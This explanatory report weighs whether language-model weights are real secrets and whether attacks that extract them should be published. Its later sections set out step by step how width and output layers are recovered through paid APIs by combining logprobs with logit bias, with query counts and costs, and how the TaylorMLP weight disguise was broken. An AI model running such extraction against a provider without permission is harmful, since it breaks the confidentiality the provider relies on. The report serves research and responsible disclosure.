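# Whether language model weights are protected secrets, and the ethics of publishing attacks that extract them

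## What a hosted language model shows its users and what it withholds

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers it learns in training, often many billions of them. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves. They run these models on their own computers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text and receive the model's output without receiving a copy of the model.

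This arrangement reveals more than the companies intended. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models with ordinary paid queries. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, did very similar work at the same time. They worked out the width of a newer OpenAI model and presented their method as a way for customers to check on providers. An extraction attack is a procedure, like these two, that recovers withheld information about a model by querying it.

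### One query, step by step

Suppose a customer sends the words "The capital of France is". A fixed procedure cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a list called the vocabulary. LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000.

The model then looks up each token in its embedding layer, a table with one row per token. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in later computation. In LLaMA 7B, the smallest of the family with about seven billion weights, each vector has 4,096 entries. This length is the model's hidden dimension, or width, usually written *h*.

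The vectors now pass through many more layers, which in a model like LLaMA hold nearly all of the weights. Each layer updates every vector using the ones before it in the text. After the last layer, the vector at the last position depends on the whole prompt. It still has *h* entries. Carlini and colleagues write it as g(p), where p is the prompt and g is all the computation so far.

The output layer turns the vector g(p) into a guess about the next token. It is a matrix, W, with one row for every token in the vocabulary and *h* columns. To score the token "Paris", the model multiplies each entry of the "Paris" row by the matching entry of g(p) and adds up the products. It does the same for every other token. These raw scores are called logits, and LLaMA produces 32,000 of them.

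Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a last operation called softmax converts them into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. The whole model then fits on one line:

probabilities of the next token = softmax(W · g(p))

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. APIs usually report the logarithms of the probabilities, called logprobs, which here are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the logprobs are the same as the gaps between the logits, so anyone who sees all the logprobs knows the logits except for one constant added to every score.

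The model (or the software around it) then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

As Finlayson and colleagues point out, g could be any neural network, provided that the last step is a matrix multiplication followed by softmax. Extraction depends on the shape of W, which has far more rows than columns. In LLaMA 7B, it has 32,000 rows, one for each token, and 4,096 columns, a number called the model's width. The gap can be much larger. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model whose weights Google publishes, has 262,144 tokens and a width of only 1,536, according to the technical write-up *Gemma 4* (2026). This shape limits which lists of scores a model can produce. LLaMA 7B computes all 32,000 logits from the 4,096 numbers in g(p), so every list is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns. The outputs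 therefore contain information about the width, even though no API reports it.

Width is also a rough clue to a model's overall size. The largest LLaMA model has a width of 8,192, twice that of the smallest, but about nine times as many weights, because the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width and bigger models tend to have more layers.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

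Much of the confusion about what researchers have extracted comes from the word "embedding", which does several jobs.

The embedding layer is the table at the model's input that turns tokens into vectors. The output layer, at the other end, turns the last vector into scores. The two have the same dimensions, and some models save space by using a single table for both, which is one reason people mix them up. Inconsistent names in the literature add to the confusion. Carlini and colleagues call the output layer the "embedding projection layer", while Finlayson and colleagues call it the "softmax matrix" and use "embedding size" for what this report calls the hidden dimension. A headline about someone stealing a model's "embedding layer" probably refers to the output layer, though the distinction does not matter if the model uses one table for both.

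The embedding vectors that several companies sell are different from a language model's embedding layer. A customer submits a sentence or a document and receives one vector for it, which can be compared with the vectors of other texts, for instance to build a search engine. A dedicated model often produces these vectors. Google DeepMind's index of documentation, *Model cards* (2026), lists EmbeddingGemma 2 separately from the Gemini language models. The vectors are outputs that the company intends to sell, even if a customer buys a million of them. The embedding layer is part of the model and is the same for every customer, and no company sells it through an API.

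The full set of weights includes the embedding layer, the output layer and everything between them. LLaMA 7B's output layer holds 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million, which is a little under 2% of the model. Someone who has W but not g could not run the model, because they would have only the final step of the calculation and no input for it.

Even the full set of weights is only part of the service a customer pays for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity.

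### What comes back through the API

By default, a hosted model returns little besides its reply. The sample response in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, contains the reply, the name of the model, the reason the model stopped writing and a count of the tokens used. It also has a field for logprobs, which is empty unless the customer asks for them.

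Two of the optional settings matter for extraction. The first, logprobs, returns the logarithm of the probability of each token in the reply. A companion setting adds the same figure for up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. Developers use these figures to gauge how confident a model is in an answer, among other things. The second, logit bias, lets a customer raise or lower the score of chosen tokens by up to 100 before the model picks one. In the toy example, a bias of 2 on the least likely token would raise its probability from 9% to 42%. A bias of −100 in practice bans a token, and a bias of 100 forces it, which is useful to a customer who wants only "yes" or "no" for an answer.

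Twenty logprobs out of a vocabulary of 100,000 are a small part of a model's output, and the limit may be partly deliberate. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no commercial model whose API returned the complete list of logits. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that complete lists are large and expensive to send, and that providers may also want to prevent abuse, since full outputs help anyone who wants to train a rival model on them (distillation). However, a customer can use logit bias to push an unlikely token into the group whose logprobs the API reports. Logprobs and logit bias each reveal little alone, and the 2024 attacks drew much of their power from combining them.

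Some of OpenAI's newest models do not support logprobs. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes this for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells customers to remove both logprob settings from their requests to these models. Some of the cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, still support logprobs when customers switch off reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

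These restrictions may not be intended to prevent extraction. The same changelog entry also withdraws custom values for temperature, which controls how random replies are, and OpenAI gives no reason there for either change. Logit bias is not among the settings that customers must remove for GPT-6.2, although the general reference page warns that support varies by model.

A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers, and several providers hide this trace from users. OpenAI counts the hidden tokens towards the customer's usage. If a customer has arranged for OpenAI to store none of their data, the customer's own software has to carry the reasoning from one turn of a conversation to the next, in an encrypted form that the customer cannot read.

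### What developers keep back, and why

Before 2023, developers commonly published a new model's dimensions along with its test results, as Meta still did with LLaMA. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) set a different pattern for commercial models. It disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer (the standard design for language models), trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. It withheld further details of the architecture, including the model's size, and of the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method. Google's paper on PaLM 2, published the same year, also withheld details of the model's size and architecture. The GPT-4 report does not list the weights among the details it withholds, presumably because selling access through an API already keeps them from customers.

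OpenAI attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not explain how either consideration justified them or which omitted details each one covered. Carlini and colleagues suggest that competition is a reason because these models are expensive to train, and safety is a reason because a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. That is plausible, but it fits some of the omitted details better than others. A rival would surely like to know the training method, but it is harder to see what an attacker gains from knowing which hardware OpenAI used.

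In the same section of the report, OpenAI promised to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

The word "safety" has since come to cover a second argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, describes encryption and tighter access controls for the model's checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights. OpenAI ties these measures to its rating of GPT-6 Astra as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The worry is that a thief with the weights would also have this capability, without the company's safeguards. Carlini and colleagues describe a different concern, that knowledge of a model's insides helps someone attack the version the company is running.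 A single layer might conceivably help with such an attack, but it would not give anyone the model's capability.

OpenAI still withholds technical details of its models. The GPT-6 Astra card covers data and training in three short paragraphs, which give no figures for the model's size, computation or hardware and do not describe its architecture. OpenAI does publish what customers need to use the model. Its developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the amount of text the model can handle at once (1,050,000 tokens), the longest reply it can write (128,000 tokens) and the kinds of input it accepts. The European Union's AI Act has made OpenAI disclose a little more, but only in broad ranges. In the public summary of training content that the Act requires, OpenAI ticked boxes indicating that it had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than a million hours of audio and more than a million hours of video.

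Anthropic is no more open about its models. The news article *Behold Mythos!*, on the June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the same four items as undisclosed for Claude Opus 5.

By its own account, Google has become somewhat more open. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it includes more essential information than earlier cards, particularly about the training dataset. But the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on disclosure, gave Google zero on whether it discloses which of its own products supply user data for training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card (August 2026) refers readers to the previous version's card for information about the hardware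 and the processing of the training data.

The leading companies keep their models' widths, output layers, full weights and training methods confidential, and have given only general reasons for doing so. Outsiders have shown that they can work out a model's width and output layer through an interface that anyone may pay to use. Is this information a secret worth protecting? And may someone who extracts it publish the method, or the numbers themselves?

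## What it means to call model weights a secret

Whether a model's width or output layer deserves protection depends partly on what kind of secret it is, and people use "secret" to mean at least four different things.

Cryptographic keys and passwords are secrets that unlock something else. An email password matters because it gives access to the account, and the owner can make a stolen password useless by choosing another.

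A trade secret is information, such as a recipe or a customer list, that gives a business an advantage because competitors do not have it, and that the business takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. If the information gets out, the business may lose its advantage, but the leak does not necessarily make anything unsafe.

Some secrets, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, are assets, meaning they are valuable or dangerous to have even if they unlock nothing else. RAND, an American research organisation, treats weights roughly this way when it describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

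Finally, there are facts that nobody has disclosed. Most companies, for example, do not publish the number of desks in their offices. They may prefer that competitors not know, or they may never have considered publishing it, but it would matter little if the number came out.

These categories overlap, and a model's full weights are probably both a trade secret and an asset. But a good reason for guarding a key may not justify guarding an undisclosed fact, so when a company withholds a detail "for security", it is worth asking what that detail protects.

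### Kerckhoffs's principle and obscurity

Cryptographers have thought hardest about which secrets a system should depend on. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military ciphers. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies needed to protect, and a code based on a secret dictionary became permanently useless once the enemy captured a copy. Kerckhoffs gave six requirements for a better system. One was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without writing it down and change it whenever they liked.

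Kerckhoffs's principle, as now stated, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas gives designers the rule that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that everything else, including the algorithm, should be considered public knowledge. The designer must therefore assume that the enemy already has the design, but nobody is obliged to publish it.

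The argument for the principle is that keys are easier to replace than machines. An army that loses a key can issue a new one the same day. If its security depends on the design of a machine and the enemy captures one, the army has to replace every machine.

"Security through obscurity" is a critical name for protecting a system by hiding how it works. Critics object that determined attackers eventually learn how it works, and that secrecy also shuts out friendly experts who might have found the flaws first. Defenders reply that obscurity can still be a useful extra layer. Governments often keep their military ciphers secret, possibly including some that would be safe to publish, because this gives an enemy the extra work of figuring out the design. This reply seems right, as long as the system would be secure without the extra layer.

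Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what a system's security should depend on. It doesn't imply that companies should be willing to publish their weights just because weights are not keys, any more than it implies that a bank should give away what is in its vault. The principle does bear on the claim that a hosted model is safer from manipulation because attackers cannot see its weights. That claim treats secret weights as part of a defence, and weights are badly suited to this because a company cannot replace them the same day if they leak.

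### Three tests

Three questions help sort these cases. Can the owner easily replace the secret after exposure, so that the exposed copy becomes useless? Does the security of something else depend on it? And does possessing it, by itself, give the holder power?

| | Cheap to replace once exposed? | Does the security of something else rest on it? | Does possession alone confer power? |
|---|---|---|---|
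| Password | Yes | Yes, the account | Only through the account, until the owner changes it |
| Source code | No | It should not, by Kerckhoffs's principle | Some: the holder can often build and run the program |
| Full weights | No: a stolen copy keeps working | Perhaps: hiding them may make the hosted model harder to attack | Yes, for anyone with suitable hardware |
| Output layer | No, and scrambling it would not help | Very little, though it may assist other attacks | Almost none |
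| Hidden dimension (width) | No: training fixes it | No | None |

A model's full weights are more like the contents of a safe than its combination, which corresponds to whatever controls access to the files. OpenAI, for instance, encrypts the saved copies of its weights, and if an encryption key leaks before anyone has copied the files, OpenAI can replace the key. Once someone has stolen the weights, neither replacing the key nor training a new model helps, because the thief can still run the old model.

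A developer could easily disguise the output layer without changing the model's scores, but this would take nothing away from an attacker who works from the model's outputs. For example, doubling every number in the layer and halving the vectors that enter it would leave every score unchanged, as would many more complicated changes. Such an attacker only ever learns the layer up to changes of this kind.

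A model's width is an undisclosed fact that may have some competitive value. Like the weights, and unlike a cryptographic key, it cannot be changed without training another model, but that hardly matters if exposing it does little harm.

Source code is the closest familiar comparison for the full weights. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, recalls that AT&T tried to control the source code of Unix, an operating system, from about 1975 to 1995. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under severe legal restrictions, which people largely ignored. Then Linux, a free alternative, became good enough to replace Unix for most purposes. People already run AI models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 computers, and Muffett expects something similar to happen with AI and concludes that protecting weights will become less important.

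The history supports a narrower conclusion. AT&T's secret lost most of its value because other people built a substitute, Linux, which was not a leaked copy of Unix. Openly available models could devalue a company's weights in the same way. But a secret that lasts only a year or two may still be worth a great deal to its owner. Muffett is also mainly concerned with commercial competition. If a model has a dangerous capability that no openly available model has yet, the fact that one eventually will is not a reason to release the weights today.

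### A width, a layer and a model in the newspaper

Suppose a newspaper prints the width of a company's best model, a four- or five-digit number. Rivals can then better estimate the model's size and perhaps what it costs to run. If the model is surprisingly small, they also learn that a small model can perform that well, which might save them some expensive experiments. The company loses this advantage and the choice of when to announce the number, but its customers lose nothing. Developers routinely published such figures until a few years ago, so the loss is probably small.

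The next day, the newspaper prints the output layer. For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, that would take about 26,000 pages at 5,000 numbers per page. A rival still can't run the model. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the layer makes the model slightly less of a black box, which might help future attacks, and that it may reveal how different models compare in size. These losses are modest, and the company again bears them.

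The company would probably worry more about how the newspaper got the numbers. Carlini and colleagues were surprised that anyone could extract any parameters of a commercial model, and they raise the concern that extensions of their attack might recover more. Printing only the method would probably harm the company more than printing only the numbers, because other people could use the method on other models.

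On the third day, the newspaper puts all the weights online, because printing even those of LLaMA 7B would take about 1.4 million pages. Anyone with suitable hardware, and software that matches the model's design, can then run the model. The company keeps its staff, computers and whatever it is training next, but it has lost exclusive control of its product. Customers may benefit if other firms offer the same model for less.

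This is also the first case in which outsiders have much to lose. A company that hosts a model can filter requests, ban abusive customers or withdraw the model, but it has no such control over copies on other people's machines. If the model is good at breaking into computer systems, the victims may include people with no connection to the company. Copies may also expose personal details that the model memorised in training.

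The harm from a leak is not proportional to the share of the weights it exposes. Publishing 2% of a model's weights does far less than 2% of the harm of publishing all of them, because a small part of a model cannot run on its own.

### How bug-bounty programmes define model theft

Many companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, so they have had to decide for themselves what counts as stealing a model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. More than a third had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks at all. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction accepted reports of it, compared with only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

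Piao and colleagues think companies accept extraction reports because their intellectual property is at risk. They are probably right, so the fact that a bounty programme covers extraction is weak evidence that extraction endangers anyone else. The companies also gave practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks, for example that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session or that a complete fix may not be possible.

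When Google (2023) extended its bug bounties to AI, it accepted attacks that extract the "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model. It excluded attacks that recover them imprecisely or from a model that is not confidential. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* kept this wording and set rewards of $100 to $13,337 for abuse-related flaws in general.

The 2024 attacks show how hard this line is to apply. Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact width of some OpenAI models, but width is only one detail of an architecture. They also recovered the output layer very accurately, but only up to symmetry, and they prove that nobody can do better from the outputs alone for a transformer of the usual design. Their copy of the layer comes close to exact if "exact" means the same in every respect that affects the outputs, but no such attack on an output layer could qualify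 if it means the very numbers on the company's computers.

Google moved AI flaws into a separate bug bounty programme in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that extracting model parameters is still in scope. But Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* describes the category as the theft of "complete, confidential model parameters", for example through an exposed Google API. Recovering only an output layer or a width would not count under that wording, however accurate the result. This limit is more sensible, because someone with the complete parameters can run the model.

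The new programme's rewards are harder to explain. It pays up to $5,000 for model theft, compared with $20,000 for attacks that make a flagship product take unauthorised actions in a victim's account, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The $5,000 clearly isn't an estimate of what the weights are worth. The earlier rules graded a flaw's impact by privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, so a theft that mainly harms Google would score poorly.

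Microsoft's definition of model stealing is in one way broader than Google's, because it requires less precision. Its severity classification for AI systems defines model stealing as the ability to infer or extract a model's architecture or weights with only a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy. The severity is Critical if Microsoft classes the architecture or weights as confidential, and Low if they are public. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who uses only a model's responses to build a "functionally equivalent copy", which behaves the same way as the original on every input but need not have the same weights. A model that merely performs about as well as the original might not meet the definition.

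Microsoft also pays more. As revised in November 2024, its bounty terms for Copilot, its AI assistant, offered up to $30,000 for flaws that let someone infer confidential information from a model, but they prohibited automated testing that generates significant traffic. Measuring the width of a model like LLaMA 7B takes over 4,000 complete lists of scores, and each list takes many queries if the API returns only a few scores at a time. A researcher trying to earn the reward could therefore break the rule on traffic.

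OpenAI's programme is the vaguest. It invites reports of model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning, and of flaws that expose "other OpenAI proprietary information" (OpenAI, 2026). It does not mention weights or set a standard of accuracy. A model's width could qualify if OpenAI regards it as proprietary, so the category could include facts that are merely undisclosed.

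The smaller programme 0din rates the disclosure of weights and layers as "Severe". Its page *Weights and Layers Disclosure* gives two reasons: an attacker could replicate the model, and could study its structure for weaknesses. In the page's example, a researcher breaks into the computers that run the model and takes the weights and layer configurations. Both reasons apply to a theft on that scale, but they have little force when only a single layer is disclosed, which the page's title could easily cover.

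### Handing out weights in disguise

Customers who send private data to a hosted model have to trust the company with it, but a company that releases its weights gives up control of the model. Several researchers have tried to solve both problems by releasing a transformed version of the weights, which customers can run on their own computers but cannot easily turn back into the original.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, set out what it would take for such a scheme to be secure. Following the practice of cryptographers, they define security through games that an attacker should be unable to win:

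- **Weight recovery.** The attacker receives the transformed weights and tries to reconstruct the originals, to within a small tolerance.
- **Efficient inference.** The attacker tries to get the same outputs for less computation than the transformed version needs.
- **Indistinguishability.** The attacker sees two sets of original weights and a transformed version of one of them, and has to guess which set it came from. In a secure scheme, the guess is hardly better than a coin toss.

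Preventing weight recovery is the weakest of the three standards, because a scheme that fails to meet it also fails the other two. An attacker who can efficiently reconstruct the original weights can also run them at full speed and compare them with the two candidates in the guessing game.

Yang and colleagues then tested TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024 that disguises some of the weights inside each layer and makes the model run up to about eight times more slowly. A developer could give away the slow version and sell the fast one. In simplified form, the scheme works on calculations like

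w · Act(z + b)

where w and b are weights, z is a number that depends on the prompt, and Act is a publicly known function. TaylorMLP replaces this calculation with a Taylor series, a sum of powers that closely approximates a function near a chosen point z₀. The developer publishes z₀ and the coefficients of the series, but not w or b. The first two coefficients after the constant term are

Θ₁ = w · Act′(z₀ + b) and Θ₂ = w · Act″(z₀ + b) / 2

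where Act′ and Act″ are the first and second derivatives of Act. Each coefficient on its own mixes the two unknown weights together. But dividing 2Θ₂ by Θ₁ cancels w and leaves Act″(z₀ + b) / Act′(z₀ + b), in which b is the only unknown. The attacker solves for b and then works out w.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Act(x) = x³ and that the developer publishes Θ₁ = 60 and Θ₂ = 30. The ratio 2Θ₂/Θ₁ is 1. This ratio equals the second derivative of Act divided by the first, which is 2/x, so x = z₀ + b = 2. The first derivative at 2 is 12, so w is 60/12 = 5. Real models use more complicated functions, but a computer can solve the resulting equations numerically.

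Yang and colleagues ran the attack on six models ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights to within 1% of their true values. Attacking the largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor and cost an estimated 22 cents.

This result is decisive against TaylorMLP, but the paper does not show that every such scheme must fail. TaylorMLP has no key, a weakness Kerckhoffs would have recognised. Its security depended entirely on a published transformation being hard to undo, and its designers had not proved that it was. Cryptographers do have methods for running a model without revealing either the weights or the customer's data, and these are proven secure under standard assumptions. But they are orders of magnitude slower than running the model normally, which for now rules them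 out for everyday use of large models. Another approach builds the model into locked circuits that work only in a particular configuration, but its security also rests on a presumption that the lock is hard to undo.

If a scheme for disguising the weights is later broken, the developer cannot recall the copies customers already have. Even a perfect scheme would hide only the original weights. The customer would still have a working model on their own hardware and, as Yang and colleagues note, could use it to train a faster one.

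## How the output layer can be recovered through a paid interface

A company that never hands out its weights, even in disguised form, still sends its customers numbers that it computed with them. In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that a customer can undo the last step of that computation almost completely, using linear algebra that many students learn in their first year at university.

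### Model stealing before 2024

A model that multiplies each input by a secret weight and adds up the results is easy to copy. An attacker can set one input to 1 and the rest to 0, and the output is that input's weight. Researchers have studied attacks on machine-learning services since at least 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues published *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*.

Later work has had two goals, accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy does a task about as well as the original, while a faithful one gives the same outputs, including the mistakes. Attacks on language models aimed for accuracy first. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on hosted models, lists early imitations of commercial translation systems and of services built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

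Fidelity was harder to achieve. Around 2020, researchers learned to recover the weights of small neural networks almost exactly by changing an input very slightly and measuring how the output moved. This doesn't work on a language model because its input is text, and a word like "France" can't be changed by a tiny amount. Language models are also far larger, contain components that these methods could not handle, and return outputs with limited precision.

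The earlier methods began at a network's input and worked upwards, but in 2024 Carlini and colleagues began at the output. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had used a very similar method in 2021 to recover a private final layer, but they assumed that the rest of the model was public. The 2024 attack needs no knowledge of the rest.

### Finding the width

Suppose, for now, that the API returns the complete list of logits for every prompt. The attacker sends *n* different prompts and writes each list as a column of a large table, Q. Every column is the output layer W multiplied by the internal vector for that prompt, so the whole table is

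Q = W · H

where the columns of H are the internal vectors g(p₁), g(p₂) and so on. The attacker sees Q but neither W nor H.

The rank of a table is the number of columns that remain after removing, one at a time, each column that is a weighted sum of the others. All the columns of Q are weighted sums of the *h* columns of W, so the rank of Q is at most *h*, no matter how many prompts the attacker sends. If the prompts are varied enough, the rank reaches *h* after *h* prompts and then stops growing, so the attacker can find *h* by noting where it stops.

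Here is a model with four tokens and a width of 2:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, vector (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker sees only the twelve logits. The second list is not a multiple of the first, so the width is at least 2. But the third list is exactly 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. For token A, 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2. Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of the first two lists, so the width is 2.

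Real models round their numbers, so no column is exactly a weighted sum of the others. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into a sum of simple patterns and gives each one a strength, called its singular value. If the numbers were not rounded, exactly *h* patterns would have a strength above zero. Rounding gives the remaining patterns tiny strengths, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, an openly available research model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th singular value.

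### Recovering the layer, except for an unknown matrix

The same decomposition also gives the layer itself. It writes Q as U · Σ · Vᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. The attacker keeps the *h* strong patterns and multiplies U by Σ. Because Q = W · H, the result is

U · Σ = W · H · V = W · G

where G = H · V is a square table with *h* rows and *h* columns. The attacker now has the output layer multiplied by an unknown but invertible matrix.

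In the toy model, the first two lists of logits already have the form W · G, so the attacker can use them as a copy of the layer, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (−1, 2). (Singular value decomposition also produces a copy, with less rounding error.) None of these rows matches the real ones, but in both the copy and the real layer, row C is row A plus row B, and row D is row A minus row B. The attacker has learned how the tokens' rows relate to each other, but not the real weights.

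No cleverer analysis of the outputs would identify those numbers. Suppose a second model used the attacker's copy as its real output layer and produced the internal vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.4) for the three prompts. It would return exactly the same twelve logits. In general, for any invertible matrix S,

(W · S⁻¹) · (S · g(p)) = W · g(p)

so a model with the output layer W · S⁻¹ gives the same outputs, provided that its earlier layers produce S · g(p) instead of g(p). Carlini and colleagues prove that the earlier layers of a transformer can always be adjusted to do this for some choices of S.

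The number of such choices depends on the design. Nearly all language models rescale the last internal vector to a fixed length just before the output layer. In these models, S must be a rotation or reflection, because any other choice would change some vectors' lengths. Vectors of a fixed length lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. An attacker can in principle use the ellipsoid's shape to work out everything about G except a rotation or reflection.

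However, fitting the ellipsoid is expensive. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimate that the queries would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002 model, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. The computation is a bigger obstacle because its running time grows with the sixth power of the model's width. They extrapolate that it would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion weights, though they warn against taking that figure too seriously.

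Carlini and colleagues mention one other possible way to remove G. Companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. Perhaps only the true matrix, among the candidates, consists entirely of numbers that fit this format. Searching for it is intractable in general but may be feasible in particular cases.

An attacker probably has little reason to try either method, because the copy with the unknown G already produces the same scores as the original when paired with suitably adjusted vectors. The exact numbers would mostly matter to someone who wanted to prove that the copy matched the company's files.

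### Getting the logits out of the API

Commercial APIs do not return complete lists of logits, so the attacker combines logprobs with logit bias. Suppose R is the most likely token, and the attacker adds a large bias B to an unlikely token *i* so that the API reports both. The two logprobs are

y_i = z_i + B − T and y_R = z_R − T

where z_i and z_R are the original logits and T is the logarithm of the new total in the softmax. T is unknown, but it is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

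y_R − y_i + B = z_R − z_i

(Carlini and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign before B, which is a slip.)

For example, if three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, an API that reports only the top two logprobs normally hides the third token. Adding a bias of 10 to that token moves it to first place, with a logprob of about −0.0005, and the token with logit 2 comes second, at about −8.0005. The formula gives −8.0005 + 0.0005 + 10 = 2, which is the true gap between their logits. Repeating this for every token recovers all the logits up to a shared additive constant, which does not affect the attack.

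OpenAI's API reported five logprobs per query at the time. One had to be the reference token R, so each query revealed four new logits, and a complete list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took 25,000 queries. To find only the width, an attacker can use the same subset of tokens for every prompt, as long as the subset is larger than the width. For a width of 4,096, that still means about 1,025 queries for each of 4,097 prompts, or 4.2 million in total. Each query is cheap because it can be as short as one token in and one token out. Carlini and colleagues also found that an attacker can save queries by using logit bias to make the model repeat one token and reading new logprobs at each repetition.

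The attack still works if the API returns no logprobs. The attacker can set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the token with the highest logit, and then search for the smallest bias that makes the model pick token *i* instead. That bias equals the gap between the highest logit and token *i*'s. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed with logprobs, and was somewhat less precise.

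### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six models whose weights are public, so that they could check the answers:

| Model | True width | Recovered width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The attack undercounts GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions by about a dozen because those dimensions carry so little signal that they disappear in rounding at the model's normal precision. At higher precision, all 768 are visible. The attack therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be slightly fewer than it has.

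To check the recovered layers, Carlini and colleagues found the matrix that best aligned each copy with the real weights and measured the remaining error. The remaining error was at least 250 times smaller than the error of a random matrix for the Pythia and LLaMA models, but only about 30 to 50 times smaller for the two GPT-2 models.

They then attacked five OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission:

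| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The paper is inconsistent about the output layers. According to its text, full extraction worked on all five models, but its results table marks the last three as not attempted, to keep the weights secure. The table is more specific, and it matches the abstract, which claims full extraction only for ada and babbage. So the attack demonstrably recovered five widths and two output layers, both from small, old models. There is little reason to doubt that it would have worked on the other three, since the mathematics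 is the same and finding the width is the first half of the attack.

The attack can also reveal whether a model uses LayerNorm, a common way of rescaling the last internal vector. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension. To test for it, an attacker can subtract the average list of logits from every list and check whether the measured width falls by one. The width fell by one for ada and babbage, so both use LayerNorm.

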